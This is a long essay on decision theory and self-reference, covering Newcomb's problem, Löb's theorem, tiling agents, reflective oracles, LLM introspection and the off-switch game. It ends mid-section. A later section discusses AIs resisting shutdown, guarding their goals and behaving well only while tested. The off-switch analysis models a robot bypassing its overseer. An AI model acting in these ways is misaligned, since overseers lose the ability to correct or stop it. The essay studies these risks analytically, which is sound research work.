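A good track record can also mislead. Suppose a predictor always guesses that people will take one box, and 99 per cent of them do. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but it fills the opaque box for everybody, so the player might as well take both. What matters is how often the predictor is right about each kind of player. If it is right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, the evidential argument for one box requires

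p₁ + p₂ > 1.001.

The lazy predictor has a p₁ of 1 and a p₂ of 0, so it falls just short.

*Causal decision theory* gives the opposite answer. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains that this theory compares the player's options while holding fixed whatever the player can't control. By the time the player chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty. If q is the probability that it is full, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000q dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is always worth $1,000 more, and p doesn't appear in the calculation.

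The usual justification for taking both boxes is a principle of dominance. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says roughly that if you prefer A to B both when X is true and when it is false, and your choice can't affect X, you should prefer A. Accuracy plays no part in this principle either. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, think the principle is false and give counterexamples. They still defend taking both boxes, but they use a different principle, which links rational choice to getting the most actual value.

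So someone who accepts either theory should make the same choice whether the predictor is perfect or very good. The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) calls the perfect version the "limit case" and reports general agreement that the predictor's exact accuracy doesn't matter above a low threshold.

### Never wrong, or unable to be wrong

Some philosophers think that infallibility does make a difference. If the predictor can't err, two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible, because the player can't end up with nothing or with $1,001,000. The player then has an easy choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Jordan Howard Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988) are both about the infallible case. William Lane Craig argues in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) that a properly constructed table of payoffs supports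 taking one box. Craig is interested in God, whose knowledge of the future he thinks depends on what people will do.

Whether the argument works depends on what "impossible" means. A referee might retire without ever having made a mistake, even though he could have made one. Fischer (2020) calls this "mere inerrancy" and distinguishes it from infallibility, where the predictor couldn't have been wrong. Fischer had once credited Nozick with suggesting that the two cases might call for different choices, but accepted Sobel's correction that Nozick never discussed how they were related.

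If the predictor is never wrong but could be, a causal theorist can easily reply that an outcome may be available to the player even though it won't happen. Suppose the million is in the box. Since the predictor is never wrong, the player will take only that box. But nothing prevents her from taking both, and if she had, she would have left with $1,001,000 and the predictor would have been wrong for the first time.

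The reply is harder to give if the predictor couldn't have been wrong. For the player to have taken both boxes, either the prediction would have had to be different or a law of nature would have had to fail. Causal theorists then have to say whether they hold the prediction or the laws fixed, and that dispute is as much about free will and the laws of nature as about Newcomb's problem.

Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. The paper cites the economist Maurice Allais, whose work suggests which illusion this might be. In a well-known version of Allais's example, people can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble that gives them a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and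 a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Offered an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, many of them choose the chance of $5 million. But the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each, so people seem to overvalue the step from nearly certain to certain.

The evidential calculation doesn't support that habit. Each extra percentage point of accuracy, including the last, adds $20,000 to the advantage of taking one box. However, Ahmed uses "infallible" to mean that the predictor is certainly correct as things actually are. His argument therefore counts more clearly against people who are impressed by certainty than against those who think it matters that the predictor couldn't have been wrong.

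A player whose choice has been predicted doesn't always have a sensible option. According to the *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel thinks that Newcomb's problem has a rational solution but that "the Samarra Problem" doesn't. In the story behind the name, a servant meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had expected to meet him. If the servant believes Death has predicted where he will go, as soon as he settles on one city he has reason to prefer the other. Sobel's cases include agents who are only "nearly sure" that someone has predicted their choice correctly, so this difficulty doesn't require a perfect predictor either.

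The dispute about infallibility matters little for real predictors. A player who takes one box only because two outcomes are impossible loses that reason when the predictor is right 99.9999 per cent of the time, since all four outcomes are then possible. If her choice changes at exactly 100 per cent, her reasoning fails the approximation test. She would need another argument, such as the evidential one, to justify taking one box with any predictor that people could build.

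### A machine that does the opposite

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence knowing the laws of a deterministic universe and the position and momentum of every particle could predict everything that would ever happen. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if this intelligence had to tell its prediction to a machine designed to do the opposite. Her example is a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa.

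Such a *counterpredictive device* is easy to build, and a beginner could write the program. It turns a prediction x into an action f(x), where

f(red) = green and f(green) = red.

A prediction x is correct only if f(x) = x, and neither colour satisfies this. Extra knowledge, time or computing power can't help the predictor, because the device always acts after it receives the prediction. The program D in the halting proof works in much the same way.

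But the device can falsify only the predictions it receives. Laplace's intelligence could tell the device "red", privately write down "green", and be right. In Newcomb's problem, too, the player learns the prediction only after choosing. If the opaque box were glass, a player could take both boxes whenever she saw the million and only the empty one whenever she didn't, and no predictor could be right about her.

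An announced prediction can still be correct. A waiter who tells a regular customer that she is going to order the soup may well be right. Announcing a prediction makes accuracy impossible only when the person or machine would respond to every possible announcement by doing something other than what was predicted.

Sayan and Çağatay (2019), in *Logical and Nomological Obstacles to Foreknowledge of the Future*, imagine a machine in Central Park that answers questions about the future and is never wrong. A woman who heard that she would die in a train crash would stop taking trains, so the machine can't give that answer. People who ask how they will die must therefore die only of things they can't avoid. They live longer than everyone else, even though the machine only answers questions. Sayan and Çağatay find no causal explanation for this and take that as a strong reason to think no such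 machine can exist. They argue that determinism doesn't remove the puzzle, because the machine's answers are among the causes of what people do. The argument is persuasive against a machine that must answer every question, but it doesn't apply to one that never reveals its forecasts.

Secrecy isn't always enough, though. Ismael describes a version by the philosopher Michael Scriven in which the device has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction, and then does the opposite. How fast each of them can calculate then matters. A human player couldn't realistically do this to a much more powerful predictor, but a program with a copy of the predictor's code might try.

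Ismael also argues that nothing inside a universe could know enough to be Laplace's intelligence. In Newtonian physics, past events settle what happens next only if they are all the events there are, because anything left out might interfere. In relativity, a predictor that is certain what will happen here in an hour would have to know about everything within a light-hour, or about a billion kilometres, and light from the edge of that region takes the whole hour to arrive. This rules out a predictor that couldn't be wrong about future events, but not one that is always right in practice about a person in a quiet room, where nothing from a billion kilometres away is likely to interfere.

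### Does the problem make sense?

Wolpert and Benford think that the two sides in Newcomb's problem are playing different games. They call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist". Write y for the player's choice and g for the predictor's guess. There are two ways to break up the probability of each combination:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g).

Fearful uses the first, in which the predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), the chance of each guess given the choice, and the player is free to set P(y). Realist uses the second, in which the predictor sets P(g) and the player is free to set the chance of each choice, which doesn't depend on the guess.

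These freedoms conflict. Suppose Realist is right that the choice is statistically independent of the guess, and the player might do either thing. Then the chance that the predictor guessed "one box" is the same, r, whether the player takes one box or both. The predictor is therefore right about one-boxers with probability r and about two-boxers with probability 1 − r, which add up to exactly 1. So assuming this kind of independence means assuming that the predictor is no better than chance, while the evidential argument works only if the total is above 1.001.

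Wolpert and Benford show that the conflict arises for almost any level of accuracy, and they call perfect prediction a "red herring". They seem right about that, but it is less clear that they have resolved the paradox, because a causal theorist needn't claim that the choice and the guess are statistically independent. A two-boxer can accept that the two are closely correlated and still deny that one affects the other, just as a barometer reading is correlated with a storm but moving the needle can't stop the storm.

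They also mention a proof that every prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task. The proof doesn't rule out a predictor that is always right in Newcomb's problem, since that predictor may fail at a different task.

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can even understand the problem. A player who had never heard of the predictor should obviously take both boxes. The problem is puzzling only if she believes that the money depends on a prediction of how many boxes she will take in certain circumstances. Those circumstances must include her believing that the money depends on a prediction of how many boxes she will take in certain circumstances, which must then be specified in turn. The full description never ends, so they conclude that no finite mind can grasp it. On their view, replacing the perfect predictor with a fairly good one wouldn't help,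 because the regress doesn't depend on accuracy.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, also thinks there is no right choice. He likens the predictor to a mirror that shows the player her own decision, so that she is playing against herself. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem against both papers.

The regress is probably harmless. If a club announces that its annual dinner will go ahead only if ten members sign up for it, the members understand the announcement, even though what they are signing up for depends on how many sign up. Maitzen and Wilson say that "those circumstances" doesn't answer their question, but ordinary rules refer to themselves in this way without confusing anyone. A programmer could also write the rules of Newcomb's problem in a paragraph, give them to a program, and have it choose. It would be hard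 to explain how the programmer could set up the game if nobody could understand the rules.

### Predicting people

In *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, Schmidt (1998) tries to show that physics could allow an infallible predictor of people. He imagines a deterministic universe without quantum effects, where the predictors are "dwarfs" made of particles far smaller than anything humans can detect. They measure the particles in a person's body precisely enough to calculate what the person will do over the next 24 hours. They then write either £0 or £1,000,000 on a cheque too small for any human instrument to find, and leave it in the second box.

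Schmidt's dwarfs can't reveal their prediction in time, even if they want to. To affect anything as large as a person, they have to nudge enormous numbers of particles and wait for the results to build up, which takes 24 hours and one minute. They predict the player's decision 24 hours before the deadline, so any message would arrive a minute too late for the player to use it to prove them wrong.

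The appendix lists what such creatures would need. Their measurements must be accurate and complete enough to predict a person's actions a day ahead, and they must finish their calculations in time or look up the answers in a book prepared beforehand. They must disturb the particles enough to produce boxes and cheques eventually, but not so much that they spoil their own forecasts within the day. Schmidt admits he hasn't proved that any creature could meet all these requirements. He considers the first the most critical, and says he has shown that in Newtonian mechanics, under reasonable conditions, good enough local measurements allow someone to predict any event.

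Ismael's argument gives a reason for doubt, because something outside the measured region could always interfere. The dwarfs' computer records the particles on Earth, so a cosmic ray that arrived overnight could in principle upset a forecast. Chaos would also make the required precision enormous. Our universe obeys quantum mechanics, which physicists usually interpret as indeterministic. Schmidt points out that the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation is deterministic, but on the usual understanding of it, nobody could learn enough about the particles to predict better than ordinary quantum mechanics allows.

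Even if the dwarfs existed, people would disagree about what the player should do. Schmidt thinks the player should leave the £1,000, because for practical purposes the choice influences what the dwarfs wrote the day before. A causal theorist could accept every physical detail and reply that an earlier arrangement of particles caused both the cheque and the choice. Schmidt expects David Lewis to deny that taking the £1,000 would have meant there was no million, but thinks Michael Dummett might accept it. Slezak objects that Schmidt has described only how the situation would seem to the player.

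A player could also choose at random, using a Geiger counter and a radioactive source arranged to give each choice an even chance. A coin toss wouldn't work, because the dwarfs could calculate how the coin would land. But if quantum events are truly random, no predictor can be right about her more than half the time, which is just below the threshold of 0.5005.

She could do better by using an uneven chance. Suppose she takes only the opaque box with probability 0.51, and the predictor guesses whichever choice is more likely. It will always fill the opaque box, and she will take the extra $1,000 in 49 per cent of games, so she can expect $1,000,490. In Nozick's version, the predictor prevents this by leaving the opaque box empty if it expects the player to choose at random. This removes her gain but doesn't make the predictor more accurate. Nobody can perfectly predict a person who acts on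 a quantum event, although a predictor could still be very accurate about people who simply make up their minds.

### Predicting programs

Software is much easier to predict. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a predictor doesn't need to understand it. The predictor can give a copy of the program the rules of Newcomb's problem, see whether it answers "one box" or "both", and fill the opaque box accordingly. When the original program later receives the same rules, it will give the same answer. This requires no new physics, and anyone with a laptop could do it for a short program.

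The copy must match the original exactly and receive every input that the original will receive. If the program takes both boxes whenever the clock shows an even number of seconds, the predictor has to know or control when the original will run. If the program remembers earlier games or looks things up on the internet, the predictor has to reproduce those memories and search results too. The predictor can reproduce random numbers that come from a formula with a known starting value, but not ones that come from electrical noise. Commercial language models usually choose words partly at random, so a perfect copy of one could still give a different answer.

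*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) suggests that it is more realistic to assume that a predictor isn't certain which algorithm an agent runs or what its inputs are. The agent's beliefs then matter. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent doesn't think the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, taking both boxes is the only optimal choice by the paper's standard.

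The predictor also needs enough time. It has to start early or use a faster computer, and it can't wait forever for a program that never stops. The halting proof shows that no single program can predict the behaviour of every other program, but this doesn't matter in a game with a time limit. If a program has one minute to answer, the predictor can run the copy for as many steps as the program could complete in that minute and see what the copy does.

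The prediction also has to stay hidden from the original program. If the original can read it, its input differs from the copy's, and it may be a counterpredictive device. But if the inputs are identical, the program can't behave well only when it runs as the copy, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two cases.

When all this holds, the prediction is as reliable as the hardware. A stray particle can still flip a bit in a computer's memory, so even this predictor could be wrong. That possibility doesn't affect the evidential argument, which requires an accuracy of only 0.5005. An argument that relies on very accurate prediction may therefore be quite realistic about software, even if it is unrealistic about people, at least when the predictor can get the code.

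Slezak notes that Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins. Each twin gets $1,000 for being selfish and $1,000,000 if the other twin is not selfish. If the twins are two copies of one program with the same input, they will always make the same choice, and neither has to predict anything. But their choices may differ if their inputs identify one as player 1 and the other as player 2.

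Two different programs can't predict each other just by running copies of each other. To predict the second program, the first would run a copy of it, which would run a copy of the first, which would run another copy of the second, and neither would ever reach an answer. AI systems that make agreements by reading each other's code would need another method, such as proving that the other program will keep the agreement without running it in full.

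## Can an agent have a flawless model of itself?

A program that always ran a copy of itself before acting would never act, because the copy would also run a copy, and so on. For this reason, a flawless self-model is the idealisation most likely to contradict itself. Whether it does depends on what the agent has to be able to do: predict its own next choice, contain a complete copy of itself, or trust whatever it will later prove. An agent could do one of these without the others.

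### Predicting one's own choice

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and first predicts which it will take. If it always does the opposite of what it predicts, its prediction can't be right, and the agent is a counterpredictive device for its own predictions. But an agent that takes the $10 note whatever it predicts can easily predict its choice correctly.

If an agent always does what it predicts it will do, it can predict taking either the $5 or the $10 and be right. It could therefore know itself perfectly and still take the $5. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that a powerful predictor could control such an agent by telling it whichever prediction suited the predictor.

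Certainty about one's own choice also makes it hard to compare that choice with the alternatives. A common method evaluates an action A by the probability of each result B given A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $5, then P(A) is zero for that action and the formula gives 0/0. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code can't avoid this, because it is logically omniscient.

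With a little uncertainty, the formula works, but its answers can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore expects that if it goes right, it will be damaged and things will end badly, so it keeps going left even if the right path is better.

Designers could instead make the agent act at random occasionally, especially when it is too sure what it will do. It would then learn what its other options lead to, but only because it can't predict itself perfectly. It might also learn the wrong lesson. An agent applying to be a security guard might find that a rare, random theft goes unpunished, because even an interviewer who had read its code couldn't have predicted it, though the same interviewer would never hire an agent that stole as a policy.

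*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) adds that an agent can't always know how far ahead to trust its own predictions. It sketches a proof that no consistent reasoning system can calculate this for every deterministic environment in which small errors grow exponentially. The result concerns all such environments at once, so it doesn't rule out a forecaster learning from experience how far ahead its forecasts are useful.

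### Containing a complete copy

A program can contain its own source code. It stores part of its text and uses it first as instructions, then as data to copy. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) mentions that the same technique can give two programs access to each other's code.

A finite text can describe a whole program, including the part that does the describing. This makes me doubt an argument in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) that perfect self-awareness is impossible. The paper argues that a process aware of itself would also have to be aware of its awareness, and so on for ever, which would need infinite results from finite resources.

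It is much harder for an agent to simulate itself. Suppose it needs T steps to make a decision, and those steps include simulating the whole decision, one step at a time, and then doing at least one thing with the result. Then

T ≥ T + 1,

which no finite number satisfies. Memory runs out in a similar way. An agent with n bits of memory needs all n bits to record an arbitrary state of that memory, which leaves no room for anything else. A bigger computer doesn't help, because the agent that it has to simulate is bigger too. What can help is a shortcut. If the last line of a program is "take the $10" and nothing before it can stop the program, the program can work out what it will do without simulating the rest.

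*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) gives a physical version of the limit. A system's model of itself records only broad states, each covering many microscopic arrangements, so the system can't calculate exactly how its own matter will behave. This seems right, but it matters less for computers than it may appear. A memory cell counts as holding a 1 across a range of voltages, and engineers design the circuit so that the exact voltage doesn't affect the next step. An AI could therefore predict its decisions without knowing its exact voltages.

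AIXI avoids the problem because it isn't part of its environment. It considers only computable environments, and since AIXI itself is uncomputable, none of them contains it. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a person playing a video game, who can hold the entire game in mind and never has to think about himself. A robot is part of the world it is trying to change, so it can't do either.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to include AIXI in the world it models. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff prediction to its entire history, as if a single process had produced both its actions and its observations. They test it on an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. A person would quickly notice this pattern, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably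 confident of it.

Those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. They also show that joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment that a program could produce, if its predicted probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. So treating one's own actions as part of the world causes problems even with unlimited computing power, but nobody has shown that they make the approach unworkable.

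### Trusting one's own proofs

To approve a successor at least as capable as itself, an AI has to trust the successor's reasoning without simulating it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors very like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn. It calls these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the simplest design.

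Let S be a system of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean that S can prove the statement P. Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true", S can prove P itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, to show how strange this is. If S could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if S proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then it is true", S could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

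The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose S proves □P → P but can't prove P.
2. Then we can add "P is false" to S without creating a contradiction.
3. The enlarged system can reason that, since P is false, S doesn't prove P.
4. It can infer that adding "P is false" to S was safe, which means that it has proved its own consistency.
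5. Gödel's result rules this out, so S must be able to prove P after all.

Now suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Let P be the statement "if the successor presses this button, the goal is met". The successor will press the button only if it proves P. To approve the successor in advance, the AI must prove in S that if S proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only if it can prove P itself. So the AI can't approve in advance whatever the successor will prove. It has to prove each conclusion itself, which building a successor was meant to avoid. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

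The AI could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Call the original system S₀, and let S₁ be S₀ plus the assumption that everything S₀ proves is true. An AI that uses S₁ can trust a successor that uses S₀. Similarly, S₂ is S₁ plus the assumption that everything S₁ proves is true, and so on. But an AI that starts with S₁₀₀ can approve only 100 generations this way, each with a weaker system than the last.

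Löb's theorem can also make an agent take the $5. Suppose the agent looks for proofs about what its actions lead to, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be "taking the $5 gets $5, and taking the $10 gets nothing". If P is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the $5. "The agent takes the $10" is then false, and a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. This makes P true. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true (□P → P). By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, so it takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

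People reason easily about actions they won't take, so Demski and Garrabrant think this example shows that nobody understands how such reasoning works. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will turn down money. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes how an enemy could exploit the same weakness. An agent that goes along when shown a proof that it will take an action is vulnerable to spurious proofs like P. An agent willing to defy proofs about its own actions may refuse to cross a safe bridge because it can prove that crossing would end badly.

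### Answering at random

One repair lets an agent ask questions about itself but sometimes gives it a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues introduce it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and the first wins if the choices match. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because the loser would have predicted the other's choice and chosen differently. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, since it can't answer questions about programs that consult it.

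A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program M and a probability p, the oracle must answer yes if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

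If 1 − q > ½, the oracle must always answer yes, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0.

If 1 − q < ½, the oracle must always answer no, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so q must be ½. The oracle answers at random, and the program outputs 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can do this for every such program at once. In Matching Pennies, each player then chooses heads half the time, as game theorists recommend.

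This removes the contradiction, but the program's self-model gives only the exact probability of each output. A flawless self-model was also supposed to predict which output comes next.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents a limit-computable reflective oracle, which means a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI with such an oracle is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. This version can treat agents like itself as ordinary parts of the world, and it is easier to approximate than the original AIXI. But it still has unlimited computing power, so they say it isn't clear how it would handle self-improvement.

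Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy and learns to predict it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) objects that Self-AIXI has a model of itself but still doesn't regard itself as part of its environment. The paper proposes a variant of the reflective oracle for agents that do. All these agents are idealisations, so they show that a kind of self-knowledge is coherent, but not that anyone could build a machine with it.

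### Proofs of limited length

Critch showed that a surprising result about ideal reasoners also holds for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. He considered a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. Each program either cooperates or defects, which means betraying the other.

The simplest way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then even an extra comment in the other program's code prevents cooperation. Critch's FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

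Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit on their proof search, k, is large enough. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed that both FairBots would find no proof and defect, or gave a bad argument for cooperation. Defection seems plausible because each FairBot needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. But let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate when the limit is k. If p(k) has a short enough proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. This has the same form as □P → P, so a version of Löb's theorem can supply the proof.

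Critch had to prove that version first. Write □ₙP for "S can prove P in at most n characters". His theorem is that if S proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The function f(k), which limits the length of the proof, has to grow fast enough. If the cost of checking a proof is proportional to its length, as Critch expects for real theorem-provers, it is enough for f(k) to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

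This conclusion passes the approximation test. Earlier researchers had shown that agents with no limit on their proofs could cooperate in this way, and Critch showed that agents with a limit can too. But the theorem doesn't establish how large k has to be, so it doesn't show whether the method would be practical.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle to self-trust either. By the same theorem, if S could prove for every k that a false statement p(k) is true whenever it has a proof within the limit, S would prove falsehoods. S can get around this obstacle when the limit is a single fixed number, because it can check every possible proof up to that length. With 50 symbols and proofs of 1,000 characters, that means checking about 10^1699 texts.

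Others have tried to avoid Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief in which the theorem doesn't hold, but leaves open whether agents that use them would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting what the AI hands over, for example by letting its successor think but not act, or by letting the AI rewrite only some parts of its code. According to the same paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents that can each justify activating the next, without their power of proof ever falling below a set level. Demski and Garrabrant say that such results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. They also warn that an agent that trusts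 its future self for no reason may put off a task forever.

### Trust without proof

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard questions whether proofs are worth the trouble. He argues that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to start with assumptions about how likely different environments are. A proof can still establish facts about a program's code, but I think Hibbard is right that it can't guarantee what will happen when the program acts.

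An agent could simply be very confident in its future reasoning, since Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch a proof that, under their assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it maximises expected utility and chooses whichever action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The agent has to know that its decision rule will choose its later actions, but not what those actions will be.

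One very strong assumption is that the agent either knows how good its later choice will be or overestimates it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also allow each modification to change only one of the agent's responses.

A research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent whose estimate is slightly wrong. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, modifying itself can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε, so a nearly perfect self-model gives nearly the same conclusion. However, the limit on the error has to hold for every modification the agent might consider, and the proof still needs its other assumptions.

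### What language models know about themselves

Researchers have begun to measure self-knowledge in language models. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to name the second character of the answer it would give to a certain prompt. A second model, trained on the first one's behaviour, also predicts the first one's answers. In one comparison, Llama 70B was right about itself just under half the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama just under a third of the time. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some access to themselves that an observer lacks.

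*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* questions this, because two models may differ in ways that make one easier to predict than the other. Its experiments compare a model's stated judgement of whether a sentence is grammatical with the probability the model gives that sentence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

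*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the related objection that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. According to the paper, models do predict themselves better than they predict others, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. The paper also cites a test in which models had to say which of two equally suitable decision rules they would use, and did only slightly better than chance.

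The same paper describes a more direct test, *concept injection*, in which the experimenter adds the pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activity and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, which is now more than a year old, was the best model tested, and it identified the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable settings. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer frontier models still predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it.

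Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that correctly worked out its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, but not another model's account of how it wrote a "creative" text. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. It calls the evidence for privileged access "mixed".

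None of these models comes close to a flawless self-model. Their mistakes are evidence about these models and how companies train them, not about the logical limits, and later models might make fewer. Predicting the second character of an answer creates no paradox, because the model gives the answer separately and the prediction doesn't change it. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish a flawless self-model. A model that could first write out its whole answer could easily identify the second character, but it might still be unable to assess whether its own reasoning is reliable.

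### How much self-knowledge the risk arguments need

Most arguments about dangerous AI need only a good self-model. An AI might resist being switched off because it expects to achieve less if it is off, and it doesn't have to predict each of its future decisions to expect this. An AI that wants to keep its goals needs only to see that a version of itself with different goals would probably do less to achieve the current ones. An AI that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards needs a rough idea of how it would act in each situation and what its testers would notice. People do all these things with very imperfect knowledge of themselves.

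The argument that a self-improving AI would *certainly* keep its original goals is different. Suppose it rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that they survive is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If an AI rewrote itself a million times, the chance of corrupting its goal in each rewrite would have to be about one in a billion to keep the total risk near 0.1 per cent. This is why some researchers want proofs, and why the Löbian obstacle matters to them. But the AI might notice a corrupted goal and restore an earlier version, and then the errors wouldn't simply add up.

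A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, thinks the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence. He would rather work on systems that can become very powerful while the top level of their learning algorithm stays fixed. Such a system never has to approve a complete replacement for itself, so people could worry about it, or try to make it safe, without first solving the problem of self-trust.

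Some people fear that an AI will keep a harmful goal for ever, and others hope to give it a good goal once and then leave it alone. Both rely on the AI's goals surviving every time it rewrites itself. A good self-model may be enough to support the claim that the goals will probably survive the next few rewrites. But anyone who claims a guarantee over unlimited rewrites has to explain how the AI gets past Löb's theorem, or why its errors would stay small enough without proof.

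## Does what holds for a perfect overseer hold for a good one?

If nobody can guarantee that an AI will keep good goals, people will want to be able to switch it off. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve much once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that may lack this reason. It wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is.

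The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth nothing. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so the robot's options are worth

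waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

acting: E[U]

switching off: 0,

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than the other options. If the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability q and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) on average. Waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 10q, because the overseer stops every bad action and allows every good one. The robot therefore gains 20(1 − q) by waiting, which is 1 if it is 95 per cent sure the action is good and 0.02 if it is 99.9 per cent sure. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident but is never negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch.

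### An overseer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

10q(1 − e) − 20(1 − q)e.

This is better than acting if the harm that the overseer prevents is greater than the good that the overseer blocks by mistake:

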